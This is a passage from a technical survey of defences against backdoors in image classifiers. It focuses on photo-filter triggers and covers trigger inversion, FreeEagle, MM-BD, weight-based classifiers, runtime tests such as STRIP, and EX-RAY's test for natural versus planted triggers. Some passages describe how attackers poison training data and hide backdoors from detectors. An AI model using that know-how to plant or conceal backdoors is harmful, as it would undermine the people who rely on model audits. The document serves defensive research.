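FeatureRE and UNICORN must guess the target class and then look for activations linked to the backdoor, without any triggered image to learn from. In *Towards Reliable and Efficient Backdoor Trigger Inversion via Decoupling Benign Features*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024) attribute the methods' slow scans and poor reconstructions to this. In their tests with a trigger that varies between images, the images that both methods recovered produced activations quite unlike those of the attacker's images.

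Their method, BTI-DBF, begins with what the defender does have, which is clean images with correct labels. It looks for the activations that the model needs to classify them. With A and B as before and y as the correct label, the first step is

minimise over m: Σ [L(B(m ⊙ A(x)), y) − L(B((1 − m) ⊙ A(x)), y)]

The selected activations should be enough for correct answers, and the remaining ones should lead to wrong answers. The second step trains a network G to transform images:

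minimise over G: Σ [‖m ⊙ (A(x) − A(G(x)))‖ − ‖(1 − m) ⊙ (A(x) − A(G(x)))‖], with ‖x − G(x)‖ ≤ τ

G should leave the selected activations unchanged and change the others as much as possible. Neither step uses the target class, so one search replaces a separate search for each class. Xu, Huang and colleagues use G to repair models by fine-tuning them on G's images with the correct labels, or by training a second network to remove the trigger from incoming images.

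Xu, Liu and colleagues identified a flaw in the first step. Nothing limits the size of the mask, so the search can meet its objective by selecting almost every activation, without finding anything related to a backdoor. The model then classifies well from the selected activations and can only guess from the rest. In a ten-class model, guessing uniformly gives a loss of ln 10, or 2.30, which they observed when the mask was nearly full.

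Adding a penalty on the size of the mask fixed this. In tests with 20 ResNet18 models per attack, the original method found five patch models, seven warp models and none of the models with a faint pattern blended over the whole image. The corrected version found 18, 18 and 20, respectively.

Detecting an image-wide backdoor is easier than reconstructing its trigger. In *REFINE* (2025), a paper on a defence that avoids inversion, BTI-DBF recovered a patch trigger well, but when the attack blended a pattern over the whole image, the result was very different from the real trigger. Repair tests in *BAN* showed a similar gap. After repair with BTI-DBF, the blended trigger still worked on every image, while the patch worked on 13%.

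### BAN: changing the weights, not the images

BAN detects backdoors without recovering a transformation. It adjusts each neuron's weights slightly, by up to 30% for CIFAR-10, choosing the adjustments that cause the most mistakes on clean images. In a backdoored model, these adjustments activate the shortcut that the attacker trained in, so many of the mistakes fall on the target class instead of spreading over many classes as they do in a clean model.

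Because the result varied from run to run, Xu, Liu and colleagues combined this with the corrected mask from BTI-DBF. They ran clean images through the adjusted model, kept only the activations outside the mask, and flagged the model if its predictions concentrated on one class. This gives the defender a verdict and a probable target class, but does not reconstruct the filter.

The weight of the mask penalty has to be chosen carefully. In their CIFAR-10 example, the mask selected 7,898 of the 8,192 activations at a weight of 0.7 but only 597 at 0.8. The default, 0.75, is between these two weights. They chose it based on the size of the mask, which a defender can measure without knowing about any backdoor, but another network may need a different value.

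They compared the methods on 60 models of each kind, split equally among three architectures. The table shows the totals of their counts of flagged models. "BTI-DBF" is the corrected version.

| Method | Clean models flagged | Patch | Blended pattern | Warp | Fewer colour levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 0 | 56 | 59 | 34 | 9 |
| FeatureRE | 10 | 46 | 48 | 47 | 33 |
| UNICORN | 20 | 49 | 55 | 55 | 40 |
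| BTI-DBF | 9 | 53 | 55 | 48 | 50 |
| BAN | 0 | 59 | 55 | 59 | 58 |

The comparison doesn't include a photo filter. The closest attack reduces the number of colour levels, which also recomputes the colours of the whole image. BAN detected 58 of the 60 models with this backdoor and raised no false alarms, which is promising for filters but doesn't show that it would detect Kelvin or Nashville. Xu, Liu and colleagues also ran the test themselves, with their own method at settings they understood well.

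The results for the older methods are more informative because they differ so much from those in the original papers. UNICORN flagged a third of the clean models, compared with one in 20 in its own test, and FeatureRE flagged a sixth. Neural Cleanse outperformed both methods on patches and blended patterns. Xu, Liu and colleagues suggest that methods based on activations depend on the trigger having a strong, separate effect inside the model, which a simple patch may not have.

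### Work from 2025 and 2026

Researchers still disagree about how closely the recovered trigger must match the attacker's. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) argues that finding any change that activates the backdoor is enough to detect it. The paper also reports that other triggers still worked after the defender had trained the model to ignore the original one, which makes repair harder.

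*Isolate Trigger* (2025) argues for accurate reconstruction because some newer attacks hide the trigger among features of the source class, and an imprecise search may recover those ordinary features instead of the trigger. The paper also reports that triggers covering the full image are much harder to detect and repair.

The two positions are compatible for a defender who only has to accept or reject a model. Recovering an inexact trigger is enough if the same search finds no such trigger in clean models, but that is less likely when the trigger resembles ordinary features.

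*InverTune* (2025) applies trigger inversion to models such as CLIP, which match images with text. It uses the same mask and pattern as the early patch scanners and claims that they can reconstruct transformations of the whole image. That can be true when the trigger is a picture blended into the image, but no fixed mask and pattern can reproduce a filter whose effect depends on the original colours, as the sepia example in the second section shows.

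*Kill it with FIRE* (2026) treats the trigger as a constant shift in the activations. Adding the shift to an image's activations imitates the trigger, and subtracting it while the model is in use removes the trigger's effect. This differs from the hyperplane observation, which in the two-activation example means that a₂ always ends up near 8. A constant shift means that a₂ always rises by about 7. The two are nearly the same in that example because a₂ starts close to 1 in every clean image, but they would differ if some clean images were already browner than others.

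### Choosing a layer

The last convolutional layer is a sensible place to start. Wang and colleagues split ResNet18 at five different layers and measured FeatureRE's accuracy each time:

| Layer | Filter models | Average over four attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 9th | 88% | 86.50% |
| 11th | 85% | 87.75% |
| 13th | 90% | 89.50% |
| 15th | 95% | 94.00% |
| Last convolutional | 93% | 94.75% |

They explain the trend by noting that deeper layers separate features more cleanly. For filters, the last two rows may differ by only one model out of 40, so the difference doesn't justify preferring the 15th layer.

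The best layer may also depend on the filter. According to *Kill it with FIRE*, a simple trigger can produce a consistent shift in early layers, while a more structured one may do so only in deeper layers. A plain tint might be visible in early layers, and a combination of tint, vignette and border only in deeper ones. A defender who finds nothing at the last convolutional layer can try one or two earlier ones, but each extra search raises the chance of a false alarm.

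### Clean images and run time

Ten clean images per class is a reasonable minimum for FeatureRE and UNICORN. FeatureRE's accuracy dropped sharply with fewer images and hardly improved with more, although Wang and colleagues measured this on triggers that vary between images, not on filters. For UNICORN and the 1977 filter, the similarity between the recovered and original activations was 0.61 with two images per class, 0.66 with five and 0.72 with ten, with no further gain at 50.

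With as few images as in TrojAI's fourth round, a U-Net can learn a separate change for each one. Keeping some images out of the search and testing the recovered filter on them would expose this, but it would leave even fewer images for the search.

In their comparison, Xu, Liu and colleagues gave BAN 500 images (1% of the CIFAR-10 training set) and BTI-DBF 2,500 (5%). That is 50 and 250 images per class, far more than a buyer usually receives with a model.

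BAN and BTI-DBF don't search class by class and are much faster than FeatureRE, which does. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet18, BAN took 56 seconds, BTI-DBF 77 seconds and FeatureRE 298 seconds. On a 200-class version of ImageNet, BAN took about 19 minutes and BTI-DBF about 97 minutes. Xu, Liu and colleagues estimated that FeatureRE would need more than 400 hours, at over two hours per class.

Wang and colleagues report that FeatureRE took only about two and a half hours on ImageNet. They used the K-Arm scheduler, which probably accounts for much of the difference. They report that UNICORN takes 2.7 times as long as Neural Cleanse and suggest using the same scheduler to shorten its run time. Reese and colleagues also describe trigger inversion as computationally intensive, although its advantage in TrojAI was greatest in the later phases, when the models were larger.

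FeatureRE's printed algorithm runs a search for every ordered pair of source and target classes. Each search took 30 seconds in the CIFAR-10 comparison. At that rate, a ten-class model would take 45 minutes and a 25-class model five hours. TrojAI's images have 49 times as many pixels as CIFAR-10's, so its models would take considerably longer.

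## Detecting a backdoor without reconstructing its trigger

Trigger inversion fails if its formula can't express the attacker's filter or if its limits are too tight. A defender can avoid both problems by looking for the backdoor's side effects instead of reconstructing the trigger. Some methods need only the model. Others need a collection of models already known to be clean or backdoored, the training data, or the images that users submit.

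### FreeEagle: a search that starts inside the network

FreeEagle uses the model's weights and needs no images. It splits the network in two, as FeatureRE does. In a backdoored model, the later layers have to give the trigger's features priority over those of a stop sign, and training does this partly by weakening the stop sign's features. As a result, the model is slightly biased towards the target class even without the trigger. It might give the target a probability of 0.01 where another wrong class gets 0.00001.

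Photographs vary too much to show such a small difference reliably, so FreeEagle computes an ideal set of activations for each class c:

minimise over h: L(B(h), c) + λ‖h‖

Here h is the activations that enter the later layers B, L is small when B assigns them to class c, and λ is 0.005. If the preceding layer replaces negative values with zero, h must not contain negative values. FreeEagle runs this search twice per class and averages the results. It then passes the average through B and records the probability of every other class.

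For each class t, let v be the average probability that t receives from the other classes' activations. The score compares the largest v with the rest:

M = (largest v − Q₃) / (Q₃ − Q₁)

Q₁ and Q₃ are the first and third quartiles of the v values. Suppose nine classes of a ten-class model have v values from 0.0010 to 0.0018, in steps of 0.0001. If the tenth class's value is 0.0019, M is 0.5. If it is 0.0060, M is 9.6, and the tenth class is the likely target.

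Natural similarities between classes complicate this. A clean model's activations for "dog" also give "cat" a fairly high probability, and a weak backdoor may only bring a second class up to the same level, which lowers M instead of raising it. Fu and colleagues therefore use the distance between M and a typical clean value, which they set at 1.0 for colour images and 1.5 for grey ones. Since M can't be negative, an unusually low M on colour images gives a distance of at most 1.0, so it can only cause an alarm if the threshold is below 1.0.

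A filter backdoor should leave the same trace as a patch backdoor because the search starts after the layers that process the pixels. By that point, a sepia filter and a yellow square each raise a few activations. The search must start at a deep enough layer for this to hold. Fu and colleagues recommend a layer near the middle for networks of up to 30 layers, and around the tenth for larger ones.

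### FreeEagle on filters and on patches

The table gives the share of backdoored models that FreeEagle detected while flagging at most 5% of clean ones. The filter is the colour negative for MNIST (handwritten digits) and the vintage style for the other datasets.

| Dataset | Classes | Universal patch | Universal filter | Class-specific patch | Class-specific filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German traffic signs | 43 | 99% | 100% | 89% | 84% |
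| ImageNet subset | 20 | 99% | 99% | 74% | 78% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 98% | 85% | 71% | 74% |
| MNIST | 10 | 97% | 79% | 78% | 72% |

FreeEagle detected universal filters as well as it detected patches when there were 20 or more classes, but it missed more of the filters when there were ten. This may be because a change to the whole image affects many neurons, so each needs only a weak connection to the target class. Fu and colleagues give this explanation for blended patterns. The quartiles are also less informative when there are only ten values to compare.

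For class-specific backdoors, the average detection rate was nearly the same for patch triggers (78%) and filter triggers (77%). In the same experiments, Neural Cleanse detected between 13% and 51% of the models with universal filter backdoors, and ABS detected between 21% and 73%.

These rates come from favourable conditions. Fu and colleagues set a separate threshold for each combination of dataset and trigger, using 30% of the models. FreeEagle therefore needed models already known to be clean or backdoored, even though it needed no images. With one threshold for all the models, FreeEagle detected 65% of the backdoored ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the clean ones. A defender who doesn't know the trigger could expect results closer to these.

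FreeEagle also works less well on models trained without data augmentation (randomly cropping or altering training images). A buyer may not know whether the seller used augmentation.

An attacker can try to hide the backdoor in the early layers by training them to give triggered images the same activations as ordinary images of the target class. The later layers then learn from clean data alone. When the attacker split a traffic-sign network at the same layer FreeEagle inspected, the detection rate fell to 44%, averaged over patches, blended patterns and filters, but the backdoor worked on only about 5% of images. Hiding the backdoor in more layers kept the trigger effective, but FreeEagle could then detect it by inspecting an earlier layer.

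The scan took 81 seconds for a CIFAR-10 network and nearly 18 minutes for the traffic-sign network, because it runs a separate search for each class.

### Unusually large margins

Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2022), in *MM-BD*, also examine each class without using any images. They search for the picture that makes the model favour a class by the widest margin:

r(c) = the maximum over x of [g_c(x) − the highest g_k(x) for any other class k]

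Here g is the model's raw score for a class. The search starts from 30 images of random noise, follows the gradient from each, and keeps the largest margin. The images don't have to resemble anything, but their pixel values must stay within the normal range.

The target class of a backdoor should have an unusually large margin over the other classes. The trigger is the same in every poisoned picture, while ordinary features vary. Birds, for example, differ in species, pose and lighting. The network therefore overfits to the trigger, which raises the target's score and lowers the others. A sepia tint repeats across the poisoned pictures just as a patch does, so a noise image with a strong brown tint should also produce a large margin.

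Wang, Xiang and colleagues support their reasoning with a linear model, in which the score for class c is w_c · x. Suppose this model classifies every training image with a margin of at least τ. For an image x from source class s and its triggered version x' with target label t,

(w_s − w_t) · x ≥ τ

(w_t − w_s) · x' ≥ τ

Adding the two lines gives (w_t − w_s) · (x' − x) ≥ 2τ. If the attacker adds a fixed pattern, x' − x is that pattern, and its margin over the source class is at least twice the guaranteed margin of an ordinary image. The inequality also holds for a filter, but x' − x then differs between images and may contain negative values, so it isn't a single picture that the search could find. Even for a fixed pattern, the result is only a lower bound, so another class could still have a larger margin.

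To decide whether the largest margin is suspicious, MM-BD fits a gamma distribution to the margins of the other classes. If H is the share of that distribution below the largest margin and K is the number of classes, then

p = 1 − H^(K−1)

MM-BD flags the model if p is below 0.05. The exponent is needed because the largest of many values is often large by chance. The largest margin has to exceed 99.4% of the fitted distribution when there are ten classes, and 99.9% when there are 43.

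Wang, Xiang and colleagues tested their detector on patches, blended patches and patterns added to the image, including a faint chessboard covering the whole image. They also report success with image warping, but they didn't test a photo filter. Severely unbalanced training data can produce a large margin without any backdoor, which would cause a false alarm.

Hussein, Subramaniam Janakiraman and AbdAlmageed (2024) later tested MM-BD on models with patch backdoors in *TRIGS*. Its ROC-AUC was 0.90 on CIFAR-10 and 1.00 on a 200-class version of ImageNet, but only 0.59 on vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of small tiles. Hussein et al. suspect that backdoors don't produce the large margin in this type of network.

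The defender can also use the method to repair a model without reconstructing its trigger. The defender caps every neuron's activation as low as possible while keeping accuracy on a few clean images above a chosen level. In the previous section's two-activation example, a₂ rises to 8 under the sepia filter but stays near 1 in clean images, so a cap slightly above 1 would remove most of the filter's effect.

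### An outlier in the last layer

A quicker check uses only the weights in the network's final layer, where each class has its own row. Reese and colleagues report that a universal backdoor usually leaves too many positive weights in the target class's row. The network has to assign triggered images of every kind to that class, and large positive weights make this possible because the activations entering the layer are normally zero or positive.

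The defender adds up each row and applies Dixon's Q-test, which divides the gap between the most extreme value and its neighbour by the range of all values. Suppose the ten sums run from 4.0 to 9.0 and the second-largest is 5.5. Then Q = 3.5 / 5.0 = 0.70, well above the usual limit of about 0.47 for ten values.

This argument doesn't depend on how the trigger looks, so it should apply to universal filters. It is weaker for class-specific backdoors, which only need triggered images from one or two other classes to be classified as the target. The row sums also vary naturally between architectures and datasets, and Reese and colleagues suggest using known clean and backdoored models to set the limit.

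### Classifying a model by its weights

A defender with many such reference models can train a classifier to distinguish the two groups. Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, fit a logistic regression that uses every weight of a network as a feature. All the models must have the same architecture, so that each weight has a counterpart in the others.

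Huster and colleagues found that backdoored models in TrojAI's September 2022 image round did not have larger weights than clean ones, even though backdoored models react strongly to the trigger. Separating the models by the average size of their weights was no better than guessing. But a classifier that received the size of each layer's weights separately was right 64% of the time, so the weights did contain some information about the backdoor.

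A network can have hundreds of millions of weights, far too many for a few hundred reference models. The method therefore ranks the weights by how well each one separates the two groups on its own:

σ = |AUC − 0.5|

It keeps the 1,000 weights with the highest σ. Most versions first select the 25 most informative blocks of weights, because a huge block could otherwise crowd out a small but useful one.

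Swapping two neurons along with their connections changes the list of weights but not what the network computes, and Reese and colleagues point out that an attacker can easily do this on purpose. Sorting the weights within each block removes the effect of such swaps but discards the weights' positions.

Many models start from the same public network, which the developer fine-tunes for a new task. Subtracting the starting network's weights leaves only what fine-tuning changed.

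### A worked example with four weights

Suppose a block contains only four weights, whose values in the starting network are 0.2, −0.4, 0.5 and −0.1. The defender has two clean reference models, two reference models with a sepia backdoor, and one suspect model. The backdoor needs one strong connection from the brown tint to the target class, but that connection is in a different place in each backdoored model.

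| Model | Weights as stored | Sorted | Difference from the sorted starting network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting network | 0.2, −0.4, 0.5, −0.1 | −0.4, −0.1, 0.2, 0.5 | – |
| Clean 1 | 0.2, −0.4, 0.6, −0.1 | −0.4, −0.1, 0.2, 0.6 | 0, 0, 0, 0.1 |
| Clean 2 | 0.5, 0.2, −0.4, −0.2 | −0.4, −0.2, 0.2, 0.5 | 0, −0.1, 0, 0 |
| Backdoored 1 | 0.9, −0.1, −0.5, 0.2 | −0.5, −0.1, 0.2, 0.9 | −0.1, 0, 0, 0.4 |
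| Backdoored 2 | 0.0, 0.8, 0.2, −0.4 | −0.4, 0.0, 0.2, 0.8 | 0, 0.1, 0, 0.3 |
| Suspect | −0.1, 0.3, 0.8, −0.4 | −0.4, −0.1, 0.3, 0.8 | 0, 0, 0.1, 0.3 |

In the last column, the fourth number is higher in both backdoored models than in either clean one. Its AUC is 1 and its σ is 0.5, the highest possible. The other three have σ values of 0.25, 0.375 and 0, so the defender keeps only the fourth number, d.

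Logistic regression converts d into a probability. With a weight of 20 and a constant of −4, the formula is

probability of a backdoor = 1 / (1 + e^(−(20d − 4)))

The suspect has d = 0.3, which gives 0.88. The clean models get 0.12 and 0.02, and the backdoored ones get 0.98 and 0.88. Without sorting, the large weight would be first in one backdoored model, second in the other and third in the suspect, so checking any single position would miss it in two of the three.

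### Results of weight classification

In the September 2022 round, the basic version of the method scored a ROC-AUC of 0.99, while the best competing entry scored 0.96. Huster and colleagues don't give a separate score for filter triggers, but the round included them, so the overall score puts a lower limit on it. If a quarter of the backdoored models had a filter trigger, the method would have needed at least 0.94 on those models for the overall score to round to 0.99, even with a perfect score on the rest. Filter backdoors therefore seem to leave a trace in the weights, at least when the reference models contain similar backdoors.

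Reese and colleagues describe another entry in the same round, which used histograms of the weights and of related quantities called eigenvalues. It scored only 0.68, so the trace is easy to miss with a cruder summary.

The closest evidence on whether a detector trained on patch backdoors can detect filter backdoors comes from 400 small models that Huster and colleagues trained on greyscale pictures of clothing. Half of the backdoored models had a checkerboard trigger and half a watermark, which changes pixel values only slightly. With sorting, detectors trained on the checkerboard models scored 0.99 and 1.00 on the watermark models, while those trained on the watermark models scored 0.97 and 0.83 on the checkerboard models. A colour filter could be harder to detect because, unlike a watermark, it isn't a fixed pattern.

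Sorting helped most with models trained from scratch. It raised the ROC-AUC from 0.44 to 0.90 on one set of traffic-sign models and from 0.71 to 1.00 on CIFAR-10. Huster and colleagues say sorting makes results slightly worse for fine-tuned models, but their figures are inconsistent. The September 2022 leaderboard score was 0.99 with or without sorting, while a breakdown by architecture shows drops from 1.00 to 0.80 and from 0.98 to 0.81.

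The method usually needs about 50 reference models that have the same architecture as the suspect model and resemble it. In TrojAI's thirteenth round, on object detection, the test models had different triggers from the training models and came from a different distribution. The basic version scored 0.52, barely above chance. Only one entry exceeded 0.8, and it used trigger inversion.

### Signatures made from gradients

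TRIGS also learns from reference models but doesn't compare their weights directly. For every class, it searches for one image that maximizes the class's raw score and another that minimizes it. The search starts from random noise and penalizes large pixel values and differences between neighbouring pixels. The resulting images form the model's signature, and an image classifier learns to tell the signatures of clean models from those of backdoored ones. Since a signature consists of images, the reference models can have a different architecture from the suspect model.

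A strong trigger should appear in these images because adding it easily lowers the score of any class except the target. In CIFAR-10 models whose trigger was a patch in one corner, Hussein and colleagues saw marks in the corners of the signature. The marks were clearer in the images that lowered a score than in those that raised one.

A model with 1,000 classes has 2,000 such images. A shorter version of the signature therefore records only statistics for each pixel position, such as the mean, spread and quartiles across the images. Its ROC-AUC was 0.99 on CIFAR-10, 1.00 on the 200-class ImageNet models, and 0.84 on the vision transformers, where the full set of images scored 0.94.

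All of these models had patch triggers, and Hussein and colleagues assume the trigger is small. A filter should leave a colour cast across the whole signature rather than marks in a corner. The penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels wouldn't remove an even tint. But the statistics combine the red, green and blue values, so a tint that raises red by 40 and lowers blue by 40 leaves the mean unchanged and shows only as a wider spread. For filters, it would be safer to use the full images or separate statistics for each colour.

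TRIGS needs more reference models than weight classification. Its accuracy changed little when Hussein and colleagues reduced the number from 1,000 to 250, but it could drop with only 100. When the suspect model had a different architecture from the reference models, the ROC-AUC was about 0.8 to 0.9.

### Neurons that fire together

Topological detection examines which neurons become active at the same time. The defender runs a set of images through the network, measures the correlation between each pair of neurons, and connects the most strongly correlated pairs. Gradually lowering the required correlation adds connections, so separate groups merge and loops appear and disappear. Persistent homology records when these changes happen. A classifier trained on reference models can use this record to detect patterns typical of a backdoor, such as a strong direct link between an early layer and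 a late one.

A filter backdoor could plausibly create such a link, because early layers already respond to colour and the backdoor connects that response to the target class. Ordinary photographs also vary in how brown they are, so the link might show even when no image has had the full filter applied. A patch trigger, by contrast, may never occur in clean images.

TopoTrigger, an inversion method described by Reese and colleagues, also uses persistent homology, but to favor triggers made of few connected pieces. This helps find a compact patch but doesn't extend to filters, which have no pieces to connect.

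### When the training data are available

A company that trains its own model on purchased images can inspect those images. In activation clustering, the defender takes all the training images with one label, records the model's late-layer activations for each image, and divides the images into two groups by activation. If some of the images are poisoned, one group should consist mostly of them; otherwise, the division is usually arbitrary.

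In the two-activation example, genuine speed limit signs have a low a₂, and filtered stop signs with the same label have an a₂ of about 8. The two groups are far apart even though the filter changed every pixel. Spectral signatures use this separation. The defender subtracts the label's average activations from each image's, finds the direction in which the images vary most, and scores each image by its squared distance from the average along that direction.

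Suppose 90 genuine signs have an a₂ of 1, 10 filtered ones have an a₂ of 8, and this is the direction of greatest variation. The average is 1.7. Each genuine sign scores 0.49 and each filtered one 39.69, so the poisoned images stand out. But if half of the images under the label are poisoned, the average is 4.5 and every image scores 12.25. Activation clustering would still find two groups, but they would be the same size, so the defender would have to look at the images to tell which group is poisoned.

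Neither method assumes that the trigger covers a small area, but both assume that poisoned and genuine images produce separable activations in the chosen layer. An attacker who controls the whole training process can try to prevent this separation.

SCAn, another method of this kind, splits each image's activations into a part that reflects its class and a part that reflects variation within the class. It then compares the variation across classes. Fu and colleagues say that it works against class-specific backdoors. Like the other methods, though, it can't be used by a buyer who receives only the finished model.

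### Checking images while the model is in use

A defender can also wait for the attacker to use the trigger. STRIP blends each incoming image with several clean ones and checks whether the model's prediction changes. Blending usually changes the prediction, but a universal trigger can keep producing the target class whichever clean image is blended in.

Fu and colleagues gave STRIP access to triggered images and measured how many backdoored models it exposed, again with at most 5% false alarms. All the backdoors in this table are universal:

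| Dataset | Patch | Filter |
|---|---|---|
| German traffic signs | 97% | 34% |
| ImageNet subset | 44% | 14% |
| CIFAR-10 | 89% | 10% |
| MNIST | 83% | 0% |

STRIP's blending damages a filter more than a patch, although STRIP doesn't explicitly look for patches. Sepia turns a mid-grey pixel into (135, 120, 94). Mixing it equally with an unfiltered grey pixel (100, 100, 100) gives about (118, 110, 97), which is much closer to plain grey. A yellow patch mixed with the same grey becomes (178, 178, 50) and is still clearly yellow. For class-specific backdoors, STRIP detected at most 11% of the models with either type of trigger, because the blended picture may no longer look like the source class.

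Scaling tests such as SCALE-UP multiply all pixel values by numbers such as 2 or 3, cap the results at 255, and treat an image as suspicious if the model's prediction stays the same each time. Pure yellow, (255, 255, 0), doesn't change under this test. The sepia pixel becomes (255, 240, 188) when doubled and plain white when tripled. A dark sepia pixel such as (54, 48, 37) keeps its tint when tripled, so the test may still work on dark pictures. A defender could improve the test for filters by multiplying by numbers below 1, which preserves the ratios between the colours.

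Other defences depend more directly on a local trigger. Februus finds the region that most influenced the model's answer, removes it, and checks whether the answer changes. Fu and colleagues note that Februus has trouble finding such a region for filters and blended patterns. Reese and colleagues report that one team in TrojAI blurred incoming images because triggers often contain fine detail. But blurring doesn't remove a sepia tint, so the backdoor may still work. Blurring a sepia picture gives the same result as applying sepia to a blurred one, apart from pixels that reach the maximum value.

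A dropout test runs the same image through the network five times with some neurons randomly switched off, then compares the average confidence with the confidence when all neurons are on. Triggered images should lose less confidence than clean ones. The test makes no assumption about the trigger's area and could in principle detect a filter whose effect spreads over many neurons. Teams used it in TrojAI's image repair round.

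All of these tests require the defender to deploy a model before knowing whether it is safe. Fu and colleagues consider that unacceptable for uses such as autonomous driving.

### Large models and verdicts without a trigger

The trace of a backdoor may be weaker in larger models. Reese and colleagues show that, for one dataset and one type of trigger, detection from weight statistics worked less well as model size increased. A small network has to change some weights noticeably to learn the backdoor, while a large one can spread the change over many weights. They add that larger models also produce more measurements, which require more reference models, so network size may not be the only cause. In the September 2022 round, weight classification did slightly worse on MobileNet, a network designed for phones, than on the ResNet and vision transformer models.

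A high score from any of these methods is also hard to act on. A buyer can tell a supplier that a model has an 88% probability of containing a backdoor, but can't show the supplier a picture that the model misclassifies. Reese and colleagues suggest using weight analysis as a quick first check and then trying trigger inversion on the models it flags.

FreeEagle and MM-BD can reduce the computation needed for the second step because they also identify a likely target class. In a model with 25 classes, a search for class-specific triggers then has to cover 24 pairs of classes instead of 600. Weight classification and TRIGS provide only a score, so the full search is still necessary. If inversion then finds no working filter, the model is still suspect.

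## Telling a planted filter trigger from a natural weakness

Finding a filter that works as a trigger doesn't prove that anyone planted it. Some filters also change the outputs of models that nobody tampered with. This weakness, called a natural backdoor, is the main source of false alarms in filter searches. Zhang and colleagues suspected it was why their list-based scanner flagged some clean models. A defender has to rule it out before accusing a supplier.

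### Natural filter backdoors in downloaded models

In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) searched for natural backdoors in 56 downloaded models, all of which they assumed were clean. Forty of the models classify images, 20 into the ImageNet classes and 20 into the ten CIFAR-10 classes.

For filters, their search solves

minimise over g: average over the images of [ L(f(g(x)), t) + λk (‖h(g(x)) − h(x)‖ / β)^b ]

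g is a single convolutional layer that imitates the filter, and L is the same loss as in the earlier searches. The function h is a separate network that summarises what an image looks like, β is the largest change in that summary the search should allow, and λ and k are weights. The power b makes the penalty rise steeply near the limit. With b = 10, for example, a change of half the limit adds only 0.001λk, while a change of 1.5 times the limit adds 58λk.

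Tao and colleagues fitted each filter on 300 images for ImageNet models and 100 for CIFAR-10 models, then measured its success on the full test set or on all test images of the source class. On two ImageNet models, a VGG16 and a ShuffleNetV2, the fitted filters caused as many as 98% of source-class images to be classified as the target class. The altered images looked like the originals with a photo filter applied. Planted Nashville and Gotham triggers work about 99% of the time, so the success rate alone can't distinguish a planted trigger from a natural weakness.

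The 20 CIFAR-10 models varied more. The best universal filter for each model worked on between 30% and 94% of images, averaging 68%. Class-specific filters worked on between 67% and 94%. The paper also reports an average of 68% for these, but 19 of the 20 values are above 68%, and their actual average is 81%.

Across all trigger types, the search found 315 natural backdoors, with at least one in every model. Three older scanners, including Neural Cleanse and ABS, found at most 65, all of them patches.

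### How natural backdoors differ from planted ones

Natural triggers aren't necessarily larger or more conspicuous than planted ones. A natural patch in one ImageNet model covered 0.9% of the image, while a planted patch in another covered 4.6%.

A more useful difference is that natural backdoors carry over between models. Tao and colleagues fitted triggers on three CIFAR-10 networks together and tried them on five others. Most of the triggers worked on more than 70% of images, even though the architectures differed. The universal filter-like trigger was weaker on three of the networks but still worked on about half of the images, compared with 10% for random guessing. They conclude that the main cause is the training data, from which different networks learn the same superficial features.

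If the recovered filter also moves images to the same class in models from unrelated developers, the weakness is probably natural, although a planted trigger would also transfer if the developers had used the same poisoned data. Failure to transfer is weaker evidence that the trigger was planted, because a filter fitted on one network may exploit a quirk of that network.

Natural and planted backdoors should also look different inside the network, because a natural one uses features that the model needs for ordinary images. For example, fine-pruning, which removes neurons that are mostly inactive on clean images and then briefly retrains the model, only slightly reduced the success of natural filter-like triggers. STRIP failed to protect any of the ImageNet models against natural triggers, but it also misses most planted filter triggers, so its failure doesn't show which kind a model has.

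### How EX-RAY compares two sets of neurons

EX-RAY tests which of the model's internal features a trigger works through. Liu, Shen and colleagues reason that a planted trigger makes the model report the target class because of features that don't belong to that class, while a natural trigger works through the features that already distinguish the target class from the image's true class.

EX-RAY needs about ten clean images per class and a trigger that another scanner, such as ABS, has already recovered. If the trigger makes the model classify images of class V as class T, EX-RAY first finds the neurons that distinguish ordinary images of the two classes. It treats each feature map, a group of neurons that detect the same feature at every position in the image, as a unit.

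As before, A is the part of the model up to the chosen layer and B is the rest. For an image v from class V and an image u from class T, EX-RAY looks for the smallest mask M that satisfies both conditions:

B(M ⊙ A(v) + (1 − M) ⊙ A(u)) = V

B((1 − M) ⊙ A(v) + M ⊙ A(u)) = T

Swapping the selected maps therefore makes the model assign each image to the other class. Liu, Shen and colleagues compare this to a model that tells two people's faces apart only by the nose. Swapping the noses swaps the names the model gives the two people. Swapping the mouths as well has the same effect but isn't necessary, so the smallest mask leaves the mouths out.

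Checking every possible set of maps would take too long, so EX-RAY lets each mask value vary between 0 and 1, where 0.5 mixes the two maps equally. It starts with 1 everywhere and minimises

sum(M) + w₁L₁ + w₂L₂

L₁ and L₂ measure how far the model is from meeting each condition. Each loss has a weight that is large while the loss is above 0.1 and small otherwise, so once both exchanges work, the search mainly shrinks the mask. With ten images per class, the search uses ten random pairs instead of all 100.

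The result is M₁, the natural difference between the classes. EX-RAY then repeats the search with images from class V and the same images after the trigger, which gives M₂, the maps that the trigger uses. It calls the trigger natural if

sum(min(M₁, M₂)) > 0.8 × min(sum(M₁), sum(M₂))

The left side measures the overlap by adding up the smaller of the two values for each map. The right side is 80% of the smaller mask.

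With few images, the two searches can select different maps that have the same effect. EX-RAY therefore also tests each mask in place of the other. If both masks still exchange the classes for more than 80% of the images, EX-RAY counts the trigger as natural despite the small overlap. It classifies the model as clean only if all the recovered triggers are natural.

### A worked example with five feature maps

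Suppose V is a red traffic sign and T is a blue sign of the same shape with a slightly different symbol. ABS has recovered one filter that makes a clean model classify images of V as T, and another that does the same in a model with a sepia backdoor. The values below are invented, and for simplicity both models have the same M₁.

| Feature map | M₁, red sign and blue sign | M₂, clean model | M₂, backdoored model |
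|---|---|---|---|
| Red sign face | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Blue sign face | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Central symbol | 0.4 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Brown tint | 0 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Low contrast | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Sum | 2.2 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Overlap with M₁ | – | 1.7 | 0.3 |

In both models M₂ is the smaller mask, so the overlap must exceed 0.8 × 1.8 = 1.44. The clean model's filter works by making red signs look blue. Its overlap is 1.7, or 94% of M₂, so EX-RAY classifies it as natural. The other model's filter has an overlap of only 17% because it depends on the brown tint, which has nothing to do with blue signs. EX-RAY flags that model unless the masks pass the exchange test.

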